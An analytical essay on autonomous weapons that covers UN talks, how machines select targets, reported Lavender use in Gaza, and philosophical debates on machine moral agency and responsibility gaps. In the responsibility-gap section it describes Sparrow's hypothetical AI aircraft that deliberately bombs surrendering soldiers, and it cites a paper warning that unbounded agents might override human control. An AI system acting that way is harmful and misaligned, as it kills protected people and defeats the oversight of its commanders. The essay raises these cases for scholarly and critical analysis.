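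The conference settled on the word "develop" after some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The group now has two years to develop an instrument. It can also recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol, Anews reports, so the dispute over legal force will continue during the talks. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, thought that the expert group might fail to reach consensus, and that treaty negotiations might not begin until after 2026 even if it succeeded. The group did reach consensus, but treaty negotiations have not yet begun.

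Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch criticized it for not setting out the steps needed to adopt new rules.

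The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said the next talks would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes this as a two-tier approach and says states still disagree about which weapons and uses belong in each tier. Paragraph 25 gives them a common starting point, but states could still place a weapon that meets its description in either tier.

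## What it means for a machine to select a target

US policy and the Geneva text both classify a weapon by who selects its targets, but neither breaks selection down into steps. If an officer orders an attack on "the tanks by the bridge" and software determines which of the shapes there are tanks, both contribute to selecting the target. Sari tries to separate the two contributions by first looking at how armed forces choose targets without autonomous weapons.

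### Selection as a series of filters

NATO's procedure for planned attacks starts with a large pool of people and objects and narrows it in stages. The alliance's governing council approves the kinds of target that staff may consider. Analysts then locate objects of interest and build a file on each. Other staff check how accurate and recent the intelligence is, and reviewers decide whether the object is a lawful target. Commanders rank the targets that pass and order attacks on some of them. Just before firing, the crew must confirm that the object in front of it is the one on the list. When a target turns up unexpectedly, staff apply much the same filters, but faster and in less detail.

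On this account, target selection happens in stages, and software could in principle take over any of them. Sari describes three possibilities. A weapon could complete every stage by itself, but he considers this unrealistic for now because it would need something close to the computing power of an intelligence headquarters and would have to judge how far to trust a source. At the other extreme, a missile fired at one known radar does not select a target, even if its seeker refines the point of impact. The Harpy falls in between. People decide that enemy radars are lawful targets, compile a library of their signals and set how close a match has to be. The munition then finds a particular radar that fits.

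Even a weapon that US policy calls autonomous therefore performs only the last part of selection. Sari counted at least five meanings of "identify" in the Geneva debates, from detecting that something is present to classifying it as a lawful target. He wanted the expert group to drop the word, let "select" cover everything, and focus on which tasks people do and which they delegate, but the group kept "identify".

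Sari's treatment of mines is less convincing. He says a mine makes no choice because it only reacts to whatever sets it off, whereas the Harpy searches and compares. But an anti-vehicle mine that ignores a person's weight also applies a criterion, though a very crude one, and the Harpy attacks on a match much as the mine does. The difference looks more like one of degree, since the Harpy covers far more ground and tests each candidate against a much more detailed description.

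### What the law asks an attacker to check

The division of labour matters legally because Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which also reflects customary law, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible" to verify that the target is lawful. Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the object is legally a military target, and confirming that it is the object the weapon will hit. He calls the last task *individuation*. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of his argument, he writes that although rocket launchers are lawful targets, an attacker must still determine whether the vehicle on the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

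Before the table, Sari compares the Harpy with the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that can recognise targets with a camera. A pilot normally assigns a target to each SPICE-250, but Sari imagines one that searches an area for two types of military vehicle.

| Task | Harpy | SPICE-250 in Sari's example |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People supply a library of signals, and the munition listens for them | People supply target profiles, and the bomb's camera finds vehicles |
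| Assessing reliability | People set the confidence required, and the munition rates the match | People set the confidence required, and the bomb rates the match |
| Deciding what is lawful | People, before launch, for a whole category | People, before launch, for both categories |
| Individuation | Munition, from the radar signal itself | Bomb, from the vehicle's appearance, and it has to keep track of the vehicle until impact |

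This is the basis of Sari's dispute with the ICRC, which holds that legal judgements belong to people and that the user must make them when activating the weapon. Verification concerns a particular object, and when a crew launches a Harpy there is no particular radar to verify yet, so nobody can finish verifying the target at launch. If a person must make every legal determination, but one of them can only be made after human involvement ends, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, which the ICRC does not claim. The Lieber Institute article adds that the ICRC itself wants attackers to keep collecting and assessing information during an attack, which only the weapon can do after launch.

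The point about timing is hard to fault. The rest of the argument depends on treating the match between a signal and a library as a legal decision. The ICRC could answer that the match is a factual check, and that the commander made the legal decision beforehand by ruling that anything with this signal is a lawful target. Sari nearly concedes this for the Harpy, writing that its match "calls for no separate judgment about the object's identity". The answer works less well for the SPICE-250. A camera detects a shape, and a gun whose crew is surrendering may have the same shape as one that is firing. How much legal judgement a machine exercises seems to depend on how reliably the feature it senses indicates lawful status.

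Other duties raise the same problem of timing. An attacker has to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, which nobody can do properly without knowing where the target is and what surrounds it. The Lieber Institute article gives three ways to deal with this:

- The weapon sends its data to a person and waits, which is slow.
- Software makes the judgement, which most specialists think is beyond current systems.
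- The weapon breaks off whenever it might harm civilians or their property, which is the easiest to build but rules out many attacks.

A weapon that waits for a person would arguably no longer be autonomous, so a force that wants an autonomous weapon has to choose between the other two options.

### When the formation scatters

Just Security describes a case in which a person chooses the target first and the machine acts within that choice. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The formation appears to qualify as a specific target group under US policy. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to look for cover, which raises the question of whether the drones may hunt for them one by one.

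Just Security says this would arguably break the link with the original human judgement, and calls for the Pentagon to clarify the rule. The answer probably depends on whether anyone kept track of the tanks. If a reconnaissance drone followed each one and passed its position to the swarm, the swarm would still be attacking tanks that an officer had chosen, even if they had moved. Sari cites a comparable rule in Norway's military manual, which requires attackers who lose sight of a targeted person to identify that person again.

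If nobody followed the tanks, the drones have only a description to go on, and "enemy tank" fits a tank that arrived from elsewhere ten minutes ago as well as it fits one from the original formation. If the swarm would attack the new tank just as readily, the officer's choice no longer determines which tanks the drones hit. The new tank may be a lawful target, so the attack need not be illegal, but the software would have selected it. The mission would in effect have become autonomous in flight, although nobody had changed a setting.

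A commander could try to preserve the original selection by drawing a boundary around the area. If the tanks scattered at 15 kilometres per hour as soon as reconnaissance spotted them, after 20 minutes each could be anywhere within 5 kilometres of its starting point, an area of about 79 square kilometres. The boundary limits where the drones search, but it does not identify the tanks the officer meant.

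### How a target turns into a class

A homing weapon often works from a description, such as a radar signal or the outline of a tank. The description identifies a single object only if nothing else in the search area fits it. An officer who sends a missile to a crossroads where a single tank is parked has selected that tank. If the missile may search the whole valley, the same description fits every tank there. Sari makes the same point about missiles that lock on after launch.

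A wider search also takes in more things that are not targets at all. As a simplified illustration:

expected false matches = density of civilian objects × area searched × false-match rate

Suppose a search area contains two real tanks and has 2 civilian vehicles per square kilometre. The software mistakes 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles for tanks and recognises 90 per cent of the tanks it sees, so it makes 1.8 correct matches on average, however large the area is.

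| Area searched | Expected false matches | Expected correct matches | Share of matches that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km² | 2 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.02 | 1.8 | About 1% |
| 10 km² | 2 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.2 | 1.8 | 10% |
| 79 km² (the scattered formation) | 2 × 79 × 0.01 ≈ 1.6 | 1.8 | About 47% |
| 100 km² | 2 × 100 × 0.01 = 2 | 1.8 | About 53% |

The software performs equally well in every row, but in the largest area more than half of its matches are civilian vehicles. A manufacturer's reported false-match rate of 1 per cent is therefore little guide to how many of a weapon's attacks will hit the wrong thing.

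A longer search also increases the number of false matches, because new traffic keeps arriving. A broader target description has the same effect. A profile that covers any armoured vehicle rather than one model of tank will probably match more tractors and lorries. If the false-match rate rose to 5 per cent, a single pass over 10 square kilometres could be expected to produce one false match.

Real errors would be less regular than this. Software that misidentifies a farm vehicle once will probably misidentify it again, and the enemy can set out decoys. The example also gives no point at which an individual target becomes a class, because area, time and breadth can all increase gradually, so anyone who wants a boundary has to choose one.

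### Lavender and the 20-second check

In the opposite arrangement, software proposes a target and a person approves it. The best-documented dispute over such software concerns Lavender, which the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call described in April 2024. +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* says Lavender ranked everyone in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. The investigation relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. According to the newspaper Dawn, they said the Israeli army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks, and that the system marked as many as 37,000 people, and their homes, for possible air strikes.

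According to passages quoted by Longreads (2024), officers had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not have to check the reasons for a choice or the raw intelligence behind it. One source described the human staff as a "rubber stamp" who normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, to make sure that it was a man, even though the system was known to make errors in about 10 per cent of cases. Ynet reports that this figure comes from the army's own check, in which the intelligence unit examined a random sample of Lavender's predictions and concluded that 90 per cent were accurate.

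If both figures applied to all 37,000 people, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 of them, and one officer could have reviewed the whole list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. Nobody has shown that either figure held throughout or that the army attacked everyone on the list. The error rate also depends on whom the unit counted as a militant. According to the same sources, Lavender sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group. Checking that the target was a man would not protect a man whom the software had marked by mistake.

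The army rejects this account. It said it used no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one, and that its analysts must examine each target independently (The Washington Times, 2024). It told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack (quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?*, 2024). Days later, a spokesman defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets (UPI, 2024). RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says that outsiders cannot fully check the reported claims unless the army opens its systems to them, but that the evidence still suggests the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

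In both accounts, software organises information about suspected militants and people decide on the strikes, so the accounts overlap more than the denials suggest. They differ on how carefully people reviewed each case before a strike. If analysts examined each one independently, they selected the targets and the software only made suggestions. But if officers spent 20 seconds confirming that the target was a man, the software had done nearly all the selecting, because it had reduced a population of roughly two million to 37,000 and the officers' check could remove very few of those.

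One test of whether a person selected a target is whether they would have refused a wrong one. According to the six officers, reviewers usually would not have, so although they authorised the strike, they selected the target only in a formal sense.

### American targeting software

US officials also say that people make the decisions. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would field a network of AI agents for managing battles and choosing targets. Its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the network would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", Bloomberg News reported. The targeting doctrine the Pentagon approved in April says AI is expected to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it, and to compare data from several sources to check that they agree. It warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and says commanders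 remain responsible for following the law of war.

More software could also prevent mistakes. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg News they hoped for software that automatically checks proposed targets against public sources such as Google Maps and flags anomalies for a person to examine. Such a check might show, for example, that a building inside a proposed target area is a school.

AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, can imagine a future in which AI determines what to hit. He said people would need confidence that it would deliver violence only where they intended. None of these statements includes the time an officer spends on each proposal or the software's error rate. Without those figures, an outsider cannot tell whether human judgement in the American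 system is closer to the Israeli army's account of its own practice or to its officers' account.

### Why definitions based on the weapon miss this software

Neither the US directive nor the Geneva text is likely to cover software that only recommends targets. Their definitions apply to a weapon that selects targets itself, but here separate software does the selecting, so neither the software nor the weapon qualifies. Just Security expects this problem to grow as individual weapons become parts of a connected network and more of the autonomy lies outside them.

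Sari recognises that a system could fall outside the definition merely because a person rubber-stamps its proposals. He argues that reading "select" broadly, to include finding and identifying targets, prevents this. That probably solves only part of the problem. On the broad reading, Lavender did much of the selecting. But the Geneva text also requires that the system act "without intervention by a human being operating the system", and a 20-second approval is an intervention. Whatever verbs it uses, the definition would have to say how much a person must contribute for an intervention to count.

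The duty to verify covers these cases better because it applies to anyone who plans or decides on an attack, whatever equipment they use. It also gives an investigator specific things to check. For instance, an officer who never saw the underlying intelligence did not assess its reliability, so the investigator would have to find out whether anyone else did.

The duty is still quite flexible. According to Sari, Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty, and Britain gives the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is "substantial". If a list is right 90 per cent of the time, a name from it would pass Norway's test without further review. The attacker would still have to make any further checks that were feasible, and a person with the intelligence file can usually do more than confirm that a target is male.

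### Did the Kargu-2 or the V2U select targets?

Reports from two wars suggest that a machine has already selected and attacked people or vehicles by itself. They concern the Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya in 2020 and the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025. The table separates what the sources reported from what others have concluded. It relies on Just Security's summary of both cases and on the passage of the UN report that Sari quotes.

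| | Kargu-2 | V2U |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the claim | A UN panel of experts | Ukrainian intelligence, which belongs to one side in the war |
| What the source reported | Use against supply convoys and retreating fighters, and a "fire, forget and find" capability | An autonomous munition whose sensors and software work where jamming blocks radio control |
| What people inferred | The munition chose its own targets in those attacks | The munition finds, selects and attacks targets in combat with no operator |
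| What would settle it | The mode the crew used and what they entered before launch | Records of a particular attack, including any target chosen beforehand |

Much of the case that a munition attacked autonomously in Libya rests on its lack of a data link to its operator. Without a link, nobody could approve or stop the attack in its final stage. But a crew can mark a vehicle or enter a location before the link ends, as Ukrainian pilots do when they let software fly the final dive. So although the missing link is good evidence that nobody was supervising, it is weak evidence that the machine selected the target. The V2U's ability to fly through jamming is weak evidence of target selection for the same reason.

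Sari's other reason for doubting the Libyan claim is that the UN panel's account, even if correct, does not show that the munition built up a file on its targets, checked the intelligence and validated the targets on board. He is right about the account, but autonomy does not require those steps. The Harpy does none of them, and he accepts that it selects targets. A Kargu-2 that compared a lorry with a stored profile and attacked it on a match would be an autonomous weapon under US policy. The public evidence does not establish that the Kargu-2 in Libya did even this, because nobody has published the settings used.

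The claim about the V2U is more specific because it describes the whole sequence from perception to attack. However, Just Security qualifies it with "reportedly", and a munition's capabilities do not show what it did on a given flight. Wreckage may not be enough either; for example, the computer and software from the Zaporizhzhia petrol station strike could not by themselves show what the operators had told the drone to attack.

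The original Harpy is firmer evidence that machines can select targets, because the evidence comes from its design and doesn't depend on reconstructing a particular attack. When several radars in its search area match its target criteria, the crew cannot choose which one it hits.

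## Whether moral agency comes in degrees

The original Harpy, a loitering munition, can select a radar to attack, but nobody would blame the munition if it killed a family living beside the antenna. People reserve blame for *moral agents*, beings that can act rightly or wrongly and answer for what they do. A soldier is a moral agent, unlike a pressure mine. If machine autonomy comes in degrees, a loitering munition might seem to lie somewhere between the two.

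Researchers in *machine ethics*, the attempt to build moral decision-making into computers and robots, have graded machines' moral agency in several ways. Critics influenced by Immanuel Kant reply that a machine with no reasons of its own has no moral agency at all.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, sorts agents by how ethics enters into what they do.

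| Kind | What qualifies | Moor's example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical-impact agent | It helps or harms people, whether or not anyone intended this | A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built in safety or security considerations | A cash machine that checks the account before paying out |
| Explicit ethical agent | It can process ethical information in varied situations and resolve conflicts between principles | Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before acting |
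| Full ethical agent | It makes ethical judgements and has consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about something) | A normal adult human |

The Harpy is an ethical-impact agent because it can kill people. It may also be an implicit ethical agent, since its frequency bands keep it from attacking most civilian objects, but that standard is low enough that an anti-vehicle mine would meet it if a person's weight couldn't set it off. Moor also allows for implicit *unethical* agents, such as a computer that a virus has configured to send spam, and he accepts that one machine can be more than one kind of agent.

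The boundary between the middle two kinds is unclear. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, says the difference may in some cases be "only a matter of degree". If engineers program a munition to avoid a list of schools, then teach it to recognise schools, and then have it weigh the danger to a school against the value of the target, it is hard to say at which step built-in caution becomes ethical reasoning.

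Moor thinks engineers should aim to build explicit agents. He doesn't think these agents need consciousness, since a chess program plays well without it. He would test a robot's competence one area at a time, mainly by asking it to justify its decisions. A robot might be good at distributing disaster relief and poor at everything else. So Moor treats competence as a matter of degree, but he doesn't claim the same about the features that separate full agents from the rest.

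### Wallach and Allen's two axes

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines* grades machines separately on autonomy and on sensitivity to moral considerations. Allen (2010) describes the resulting levels in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, an interview for the Austrian defence ministry. A machine has *operational morality* when its designers have largely decided in advance what it should do. It has *functional morality* when it has some capacity to reason morally or make moral decisions itself. Humans have full moral agency. Allen says he and Wallach did not intend these distinctions to be strict.

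Operational morality suits machines with few options in fairly closed surroundings, where designers can foresee what will happen. The Harpy has few options (attack or keep circling), but it may circle for hours over ground its designers have never seen. They could plan for a radar that goes silent but couldn't foresee a wedding party next to one. Allen says that in open surroundings a machine has to detect the ethically relevant features itself. The Harpy's seeker detects only radar signals, so its sensitivity is close to zero, though its autonomy is fairly high.

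Even functional morality, in which a machine acts "as if" it were a moral agent, would not make the machine blameworthy. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) set engineers the goal of building such machines in *Why Machine Ethics?*. An autonomous system that ignorantly causes harm might be no more to blame than a toaster that catches fire, although its designers might be to blame. Allen and his coauthors want these systems to be ethically sensitive because a machine's blamelessness does not protect its victims.

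### Floridi and Sanders on levels of abstraction

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that whether something is an agent depends on the *level of abstraction*, the set of features an observer takes into account. At a given level, an agent has to meet three conditions:

- It is interactive, so it and its surroundings affect each other.
- It is autonomous, so it can change its state without an outside trigger.
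- It is adaptable, so its experience can change the rules it follows.

Floridi and Sanders consider an agent a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, even if it has no mind. They distinguish being the source of an evil, which can justify modifying or deleting a program, from being responsible for it in a way that deserves blame.

A program that gets better at noughts and crosses seems adaptable to someone who sees only its games, but someone who can read the code sees a fixed procedure for updating its moves. Similarly, a radar crew might see the Harpy break off when they switch off their transmitter and return when they switch it on again, and conclude that it is learning. An engineer would know that it is following preset rules, so at the engineer's level it is neither adaptable nor an agent.

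On Floridi and Sanders's account, whether something is an agent depends on the level at which it is described, which does not make agency a matter of degree. One objection is that people would also look like fixed procedures if their brains were described in enough detail. Floridi and Sanders can answer that the purpose of an inquiry determines the right level. An investigator who wants to know why a munition hit a house needs to know how its software works, which favours the engineer's level of description.

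The table compares the three accounts. The placements are judgements, since none of these works classifies the Harpy.

| Account | Pressure mine | Original Harpy | Operator of a Harop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moor | Ethical-impact agent | Ethical-impact agent, arguably implicit too | Full ethical agent |
| Wallach and Allen | Unsupervised, with no moral sensitivity | Fairly autonomous, with almost no moral sensitivity | Full moral agent |
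| Floridi and Sanders | Not an agent, because it never adapts | Not an agent to anyone who knows its rules | Moral agent |

### Ethics for semi-autonomous agents

Rieder, Hutler and Mathews, in *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Human Needs*, think an ethics for existing robots and AI should begin with limited agents. These systems are semi-autonomous, meaning their ability to choose and act is limited along several dimensions. The authors think machine ethics has focused on the wrong machines, because it usually tries to give the true moral theory to an imagined AI with human-level autonomy so that the AI will not destroy us.

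Animals, children and adults with diminished capacities are semi-autonomous agents. Rieder and colleagues examine what people owe to these agents and on their behalf, and ask how machines differ. They conclude that designers should give semi-autonomous machines principles and restrictions that protect human interests. A parent who restricts a child has to consider the child's good as well as other people's, but a munition presumably has no good of its own, so its designers can restrict it entirely for the benefit of humans.

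Designers may take this approach only as long as they do not aim to build machines with human-level autonomy. The likely reason is that such a machine might have interests that matter morally, and restricting it purely for human benefit could then wrong it. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) also favors semi-autonomous systems, but because an agent that can write and run its own code without limits might override human control.

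The proposal is useful because it can be applied without first settling whether machines could be persons. But calling both machines and children "semi-autonomous agents" could mislead, because a child's limited autonomy is an early stage of development, unlike a munition's.

### Caron's three types of weapon

Caron (2020) argues in *Defining semi-autonomous, automated and autonomous weapon systems* that people misjudge the ethics of weapons because they group very different machines together. Under US policy, many of the weapons he calls "automated" would count as autonomous.

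| Caron's type | How the weapon comes to fire | Examples | Whom to ask when it kills the wrong person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | A person fires it | Predator and Reaper drones | The person who fired |
| Automated | It follows a program that people wrote | Iron Dome, Israel's rocket-defence system | The people who decided how it should respond |
| Autonomous | It exercises its own moral judgement | None exist | Hard to say |

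Under this scheme, the Harop is semi-autonomous and the original Harpy is automated. Other sources define these categories differently. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* reproduces NATO's definition, which requires an autonomous system to pursue goals using acquired knowledge and an evolving awareness of its situation, but does not mention morality. An article in War on the Rocks classes the Harop, the Kargu-2 and the Sea Hunter, an uncrewed US ship, as partially autonomous, not automated. Caron expects an armed Sea Hunter to resemble Iron Dome.

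Caron also rejects the idea that a weapon is worse simply because no person approves each shot. Landmines and Iron Dome both work without such approval, but a landmine explodes regardless of who steps on it. Before firing, Iron Dome calculates whether a rocket is heading for a populated area or a military site, and Caron credits it with more than a thousand interceptions and no civilian deaths.

The comparison is persuasive, but both weapons belong to the automated type, so the largest ethical difference in his examples lies within a type. His categories are more useful for deciding whose decisions to examine than for judging how bad a weapon is. Even for the first purpose, they are only a rough guide when a weapon is semi-autonomous. Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous or "Semi" Autonomous Weapons?* lists four functions (trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility) and says a semi-autonomous weapon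 may automate one to three of them. If software does the targeting and a person pulls the trigger after a glance, questioning that person may reveal little about why the weapon fired at that target.

Caron's third type excludes every programmed machine, however well it judges. He says that even if engineers worked out how humans make moral decisions and programmed a robot to do the same, the robot would not be autonomous, because it would be following a program. He also says it is impossible to know whether scientists will ever build an autonomous weapon, but his definition implies that they could not do so by programming one.

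### The Kantian objection

On a Kantian account, to be autonomous is to act on reasons one could endorse as a law for everyone, which is quite different from operating alone. A machine that has no reasons cannot be autonomous in this sense to any degree, and giving it more sensors or a longer flight time would not bring it any closer.

Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, turn this into an argument about machines. They object that AI researchers usually define autonomy as independence, and cite the ALFUS workshops, which measured it by how little a vehicle needs its operator. Their own argument has four steps:

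1. Behaviour is autonomous action only if the agent's reasons can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are simply conditions that reasons must meet to be coherent.
4. So an autonomous action cannot be unethical.

The first step depends on the difference between a cause and a reason. Chemistry and biology fully explain why a mosquito bites, and it makes no sense to add that the mosquito thought it over. When a person holds their breath to stop hiccups, the action also has chemical causes, but the person can give a reason too, even if it's only that they have heard it works. Hooker and Kim classify the output of a robot's neural network as a cause of what the robot does. To act autonomously, the robot would also have to produce reasons that someone could test.

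The third and most ambitious step is that if a reason justifies an action for one agent, it must justify the same action for every agent in that position. For example, convenience cannot work as a general reason to lie, because if everyone lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe the lies and lying would stop being convenient.

Hooker and Kim apply the same test to a self-driving ambulance that uses its siren on routine trips to save time. If all ambulances did this, other drivers would ignore the sirens, which would then no longer save time. A programmer could disguise the problem by writing a separate rule for every route and hour, each too specific to affect other drivers. The test therefore has to apply to the real reason behind the rules. Since today's machines have no reasons of their own, Hooker and Kim would test the designer's reasons. For a Harpy, the reasons tested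 would presumably include those of the commander who set its search area and frequencies.

Hooker and Kim's conclusion seems to imply that a murderer does not act autonomously, which sounds like an excuse. They can reply that a murderer is still an agent, because he is capable of acting on coherent reasons and failed to do so. Agency then depends on having this capacity. That leaves some room for degrees, because they think engineers may achieve true autonomy only in limited domains such as driving. A machine that had reasons only about driving would have a narrower moral agency than a person, even if it fully met their standard on the road.

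Other writers also set a threshold. *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency* accepts that machines could be moral, but only if they were full moral agents rather than models of moral behaviour. *Towards Establishing Criteria for the Ethical Analysis of Artificial Intelligence* reports widespread agreement that a moral agent must at least be able to choose and behave autonomously, and concludes that AI so far does not seem able to do so.

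Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, adds that giving reasons is a social practice in which people challenge each other, justify themselves and accept blame. A machine processes inputs and produces outputs, but it takes on no commitment that others can hold it to. This conflicts with Moor's test, under which persuasive justifications would count as evidence of competence. A chatbot can already produce a fluent justification for almost anything. One can check whether the reason it states is the real one by removing that reason and seeing whether the decision changes. Passing this check might satisfy Moor and would go some way towards satisfying Hooker and Kim, but Battaglia would still ask who is accountable for the answer.

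### Self-set goals and unsupervised operation

Wheeler's *Autonomy* distinguishes two common senses of "autonomous". In the milder sense, a system is autonomous when people cede control to it within some domain, as they do with self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. In the more demanding sense, an agent is autonomous when it forms its own life-plan and revises it in light of experience. The Harpy selects which radar to attack, but it cannot choose whether to hunt radars. Wheeler does not regard a self-driving car as a blameworthy agent, because it is autonomous only in the milder sense.

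He still thinks autonomy comes in degrees, drawing on the philosopher Margaret Boden. On her account, a system is more autonomous the more its behaviour comes from mechanisms that:

- its own experience has shaped
- arise from the interaction of its parts, without an outside designer imposing them
- it can reflect on and change.

These dimensions measure how far a system governs itself, which supervision scales do not. The original Harpy scores about zero on all of them. A munition that had learned to recognise tanks would score higher on the first. Wheeler retells a story about a network that was meant to distinguish enemy tanks from friendly ones but allegedly learned to distinguish cloudy skies from clear ones. If the story is true, the network had more autonomy in Boden's sense than a Harpy, but no better understanding of why it matters whom a weapon hits.

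Wheeler suggests that a machine able to reflect on what its actions do to sentient beings might be safer than one with only the milder autonomy. He adds that its life-plan would have to show understanding of, and empathy for, humankind, since a fully autonomous machine could also have psychopathic tendencies. Hooker and Kim would deny that such a machine was truly autonomous. The disagreement is partly about the word "autonomous", but it also matters in practice, because an engineer who built a machine that set its own goals would not necessarily have made it safe. On Hooker and Kim's account, the engineer would also have to make sure that the machine's reasons passed their ethical tests.

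### From independence to moral agency

The argument that a loitering munition is partly a moral agent usually relies on an unstated inference: adult humans are moral agents and can act without supervision, so machines that need less supervision than others must be closer to being moral agents.

How independently something operates does not show how much moral agency it has. A mine is highly independent, since it can lie in a field for years with nobody watching, but it has no moral agency. A gunner who may fire only with an officer's approval is closely supervised but is still a full moral agent. He can refuse an unlawful order, and may deserve blame if he obeys it.

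A gradualist could try to save the inference by requiring both independence and moral sensitivity. Suppose each gets a score from 0 to 1, and moral agency is the product of the two:

mine: 1 × 0 = 0

supervised gunner: 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

The formula gives the right answer for the mine, but it implies that the gunner would have five times as much moral agency if his officer left. The obvious fix is to drop independence and grade only moral sensitivity.

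A much better position is that a system's degree of moral agency depends on how many morally relevant facts it can respond to. A mine responds to none, a munition that aborts its attack when it detects a bystander responds to one, and a munition that also recognises surrender responds to two. A Kantian would reply that responding to a fact is different from having a reason. The F-16's automatic pull-up system responds to approaching ground and has saved pilots' lives, but nobody thinks it deserves praise for doing so.

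The gradualist's best answer is probably the example of childhood. A ten-year-old gives better reasons for hitting his sister than a four-year-old does. Children don't become moral agents at a particular age, so moral agency does seem to develop by degrees in humans. Kantians can accept this and still defend a threshold with a blurred edge. John Rawls, writing about human equality, compared moral personality to being inside a circle, where some points are nearer the centre but none is more inside than another. Kantians can also point out that a young child already has a few reasons of his own. His development shows that moral agency can grow from a small beginning, but not that a machine without any reasons has begun to develop it.

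The gradualist therefore has a strong case about moral competence but a weaker one about blame. The dispute makes little difference for weapons now in service, because a Harpy scores at or near zero on every criterion except independence. The dispute would matter much more for a machine that could weigh reasons and revise its own goals.

A commander who regards even one of today's simpler munitions as partly a moral agent may leave part of his own judgement to it. "You can't offload your moral obligation to a non-moral agent," the researcher Heather Roff told the Future of Life Institute, referring to a commander's duties to take precautions and avoid disproportionate harm. A commander may reasonably rely on a sensor that detects bystanders, much as he relies on a well-tested fuse, but he has to judge whether the sensor works well enough for the street he is about to attack.

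## Who is responsible when person and machine share an action

If today's munitions are not moral agents, the blame for a wrongful strike has to fall on people. But each person may have played only a part in the strike. For example, an engineer may have written the recognition software, a commander may have chosen the search area, and an operator may have approved a target that the software picked. Some philosophers argue that when machines are involved, sometimes nobody fairly deserves the blame. They call this a *responsibility gap*.

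### The argument, premise by premise

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. His argument has four steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone has that control. The manual tells the operator how the machine behaves, so the operator answers for it when it works as specified, and the manufacturer answers when it doesn't.
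3. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own rules, so neither of them can predict what it will do.
4. Nobody then has enough control to be responsible, yet society won't give such machines up.

Someone who burns down their house with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, its maker is to blame. A lift that learns from the traffic in its building fits neither case. It might strand an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour while testing a new pattern, and it cannot improve without making some mistakes.

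The move from the third step to the fourth is the weak one. The maker of the lift cannot predict which passenger it will strand, but may know roughly how often it strands people. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge because it does not rule out errors. But people do answer for risks. A speeding driver is to blame for hitting a pedestrian whose presence he could not have predicted.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft understands the situation and has reasons for the attack, such as the burden of guarding prisoners.

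1. A war can be just only if someone can answer for the people it kills. Without that, Sparrow writes, "we treat our enemy like vermin".
2. The programmers cannot answer for the bombing if they disclosed the risk, or if the machine has learned to make choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander cannot fairly answer for a target that the machine really chose for itself.
4. The machine cannot answer for it either, because punishment has to make the guilty party suffer.
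5. Using such weapons is therefore unethical.

### Does it reach semi-autonomous systems?

Most of the responsibility gap argument does not apply to semi-autonomous systems. *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2013) excludes every existing semi-autonomous robot from the gap, because people wrote its program or switched it on. Sparrow himself compares existing weapons to long-range artillery, whose users accept that some shells will land in the wrong place. Even the original Harpy, which selects which radar to attack, follows fixed rules and has no reasons of its own. The third step of Matthias's argument does not apply to it either, because it does not learn.

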